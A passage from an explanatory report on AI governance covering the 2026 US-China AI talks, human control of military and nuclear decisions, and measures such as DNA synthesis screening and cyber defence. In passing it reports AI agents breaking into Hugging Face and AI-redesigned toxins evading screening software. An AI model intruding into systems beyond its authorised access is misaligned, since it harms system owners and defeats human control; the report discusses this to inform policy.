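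Countries can address a global problem without first ending inequality, though an agreement usually has to make allowance for it. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out CFCs, and a fund paid for by richer members has spent more than $3 billion helping them. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia, one of the world's poorest countries, which was then at war with Ethiopia. Rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 but delivered it two years late, which made later bargaining harder. A treaty that limited AI would face a similar problem if it left poorer countries without AI's medical and economic benefits.

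### The US-China dialogue

The 2026 talks between the United States and China are a test of what rivals can agree on about AI. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that they held the first session in September as part of a round of trade negotiations.

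After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The White House said Xi had agreed to the term, but the Chinese statement still uses "AI".

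Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, Washington tightened its chip rules, and two Chinese ministries objected. The next day, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

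Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer cooperation to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" with China.

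Bessent reported a more specific result, that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said this covered "any military decisions", then any "major military operation", which is much narrower. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

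These results are modest compared with the 1963 agreement between Washington and Moscow to set up an emergency hotline, which specified the route of the cable and how many teleprinters each side would supply. The two governments in the AI talks have shown that they can discuss shared dangers while competing, but neither has yet publicly agreed to anything that would slow its own AI companies. An early sign of progress would be a published account of which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and to whom.

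### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures would reduce both AI risk and older dangers, so governments can adopt them without deciding which matters more. But they cost money, and a measure that is worthwhile whichever danger matters more may not be the best use of that money in both cases.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a biological weapon, with or without AI. Before making DNA for a customer, a company that screens compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening does nothing about natural pandemics or loss of control of AI that doesn't involve biology, and a customer can go to a supplier that doesn't screen. AI can also help disguise an order. Microsoft researchers reported in Science in 2025 that screening software missed many toxins that AI had redesigned.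 After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

The value of screening still depends partly on how much AI adds to the danger. A rough formula is

deaths prevented per year = yearly chance of an epidemic × deaths if it happens × share of the risk removed

The Forecasting Research Institute's specialists thought that AI without safeguards could raise the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. To use invented figures, if such an epidemic killed a million people and screening removed a fifth of the risk, screening would save 600 expected lives a year at the lower probability and 3,000 at the higher one. A $10 million programme would then cost about $17,000 per life saved at the lower probability and $3,300 at the higher one, compared with $5,000 in the earlier malaria example. If the epidemic killed 20 million people, roughly the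 toll of COVID-19, screening would cost less per life saved than the malaria example at either probability.

Stronger cyber defence would help sooner, because criminals already shut down hospitals and steal from banks. It would also hinder people who attack with AI, spies trying to steal a model, and agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. It wouldn't stop a company's owner from misusing systems he legally controls, or prevent the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

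Keeping people in control of nuclear launches mainly reduces an older danger that AI could make worse. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. An automatic system might have treated it as grounds to retaliate.

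A person in the chain of command is useful only if they have the time and confidence to question the machine's recommendations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on those recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. Human control of launches also wouldn't reduce the arsenals or stop AI from making rivals more nervous by helping them find each other's submarines.

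More capable public institutions would help with the widest range of problems. Governments need people who can judge an AI company's safety tests, investigate an outbreak and respond when a power grid fails. On 12 October 2026, the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on preventing and preparing for pandemics. Decoster (2026), in *IHP news 902*, calls it "a small success" in extraordinarily difficult times for international cooperation. The declaration's effect will depend on whether health ministries have the staff and money to carry it out.

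These institutions aren't interchangeable, since a government that hires AI testers still needs nurses for its clinics. A more capable state is also more dangerous under a leader who wants to keep power permanently, so courts and legislatures need to be able to restrain the agencies that governments strengthen. Better national institutions wouldn't end rivalry between states, but they would give each government more people who understand proposed agreements and can check whether other states comply.
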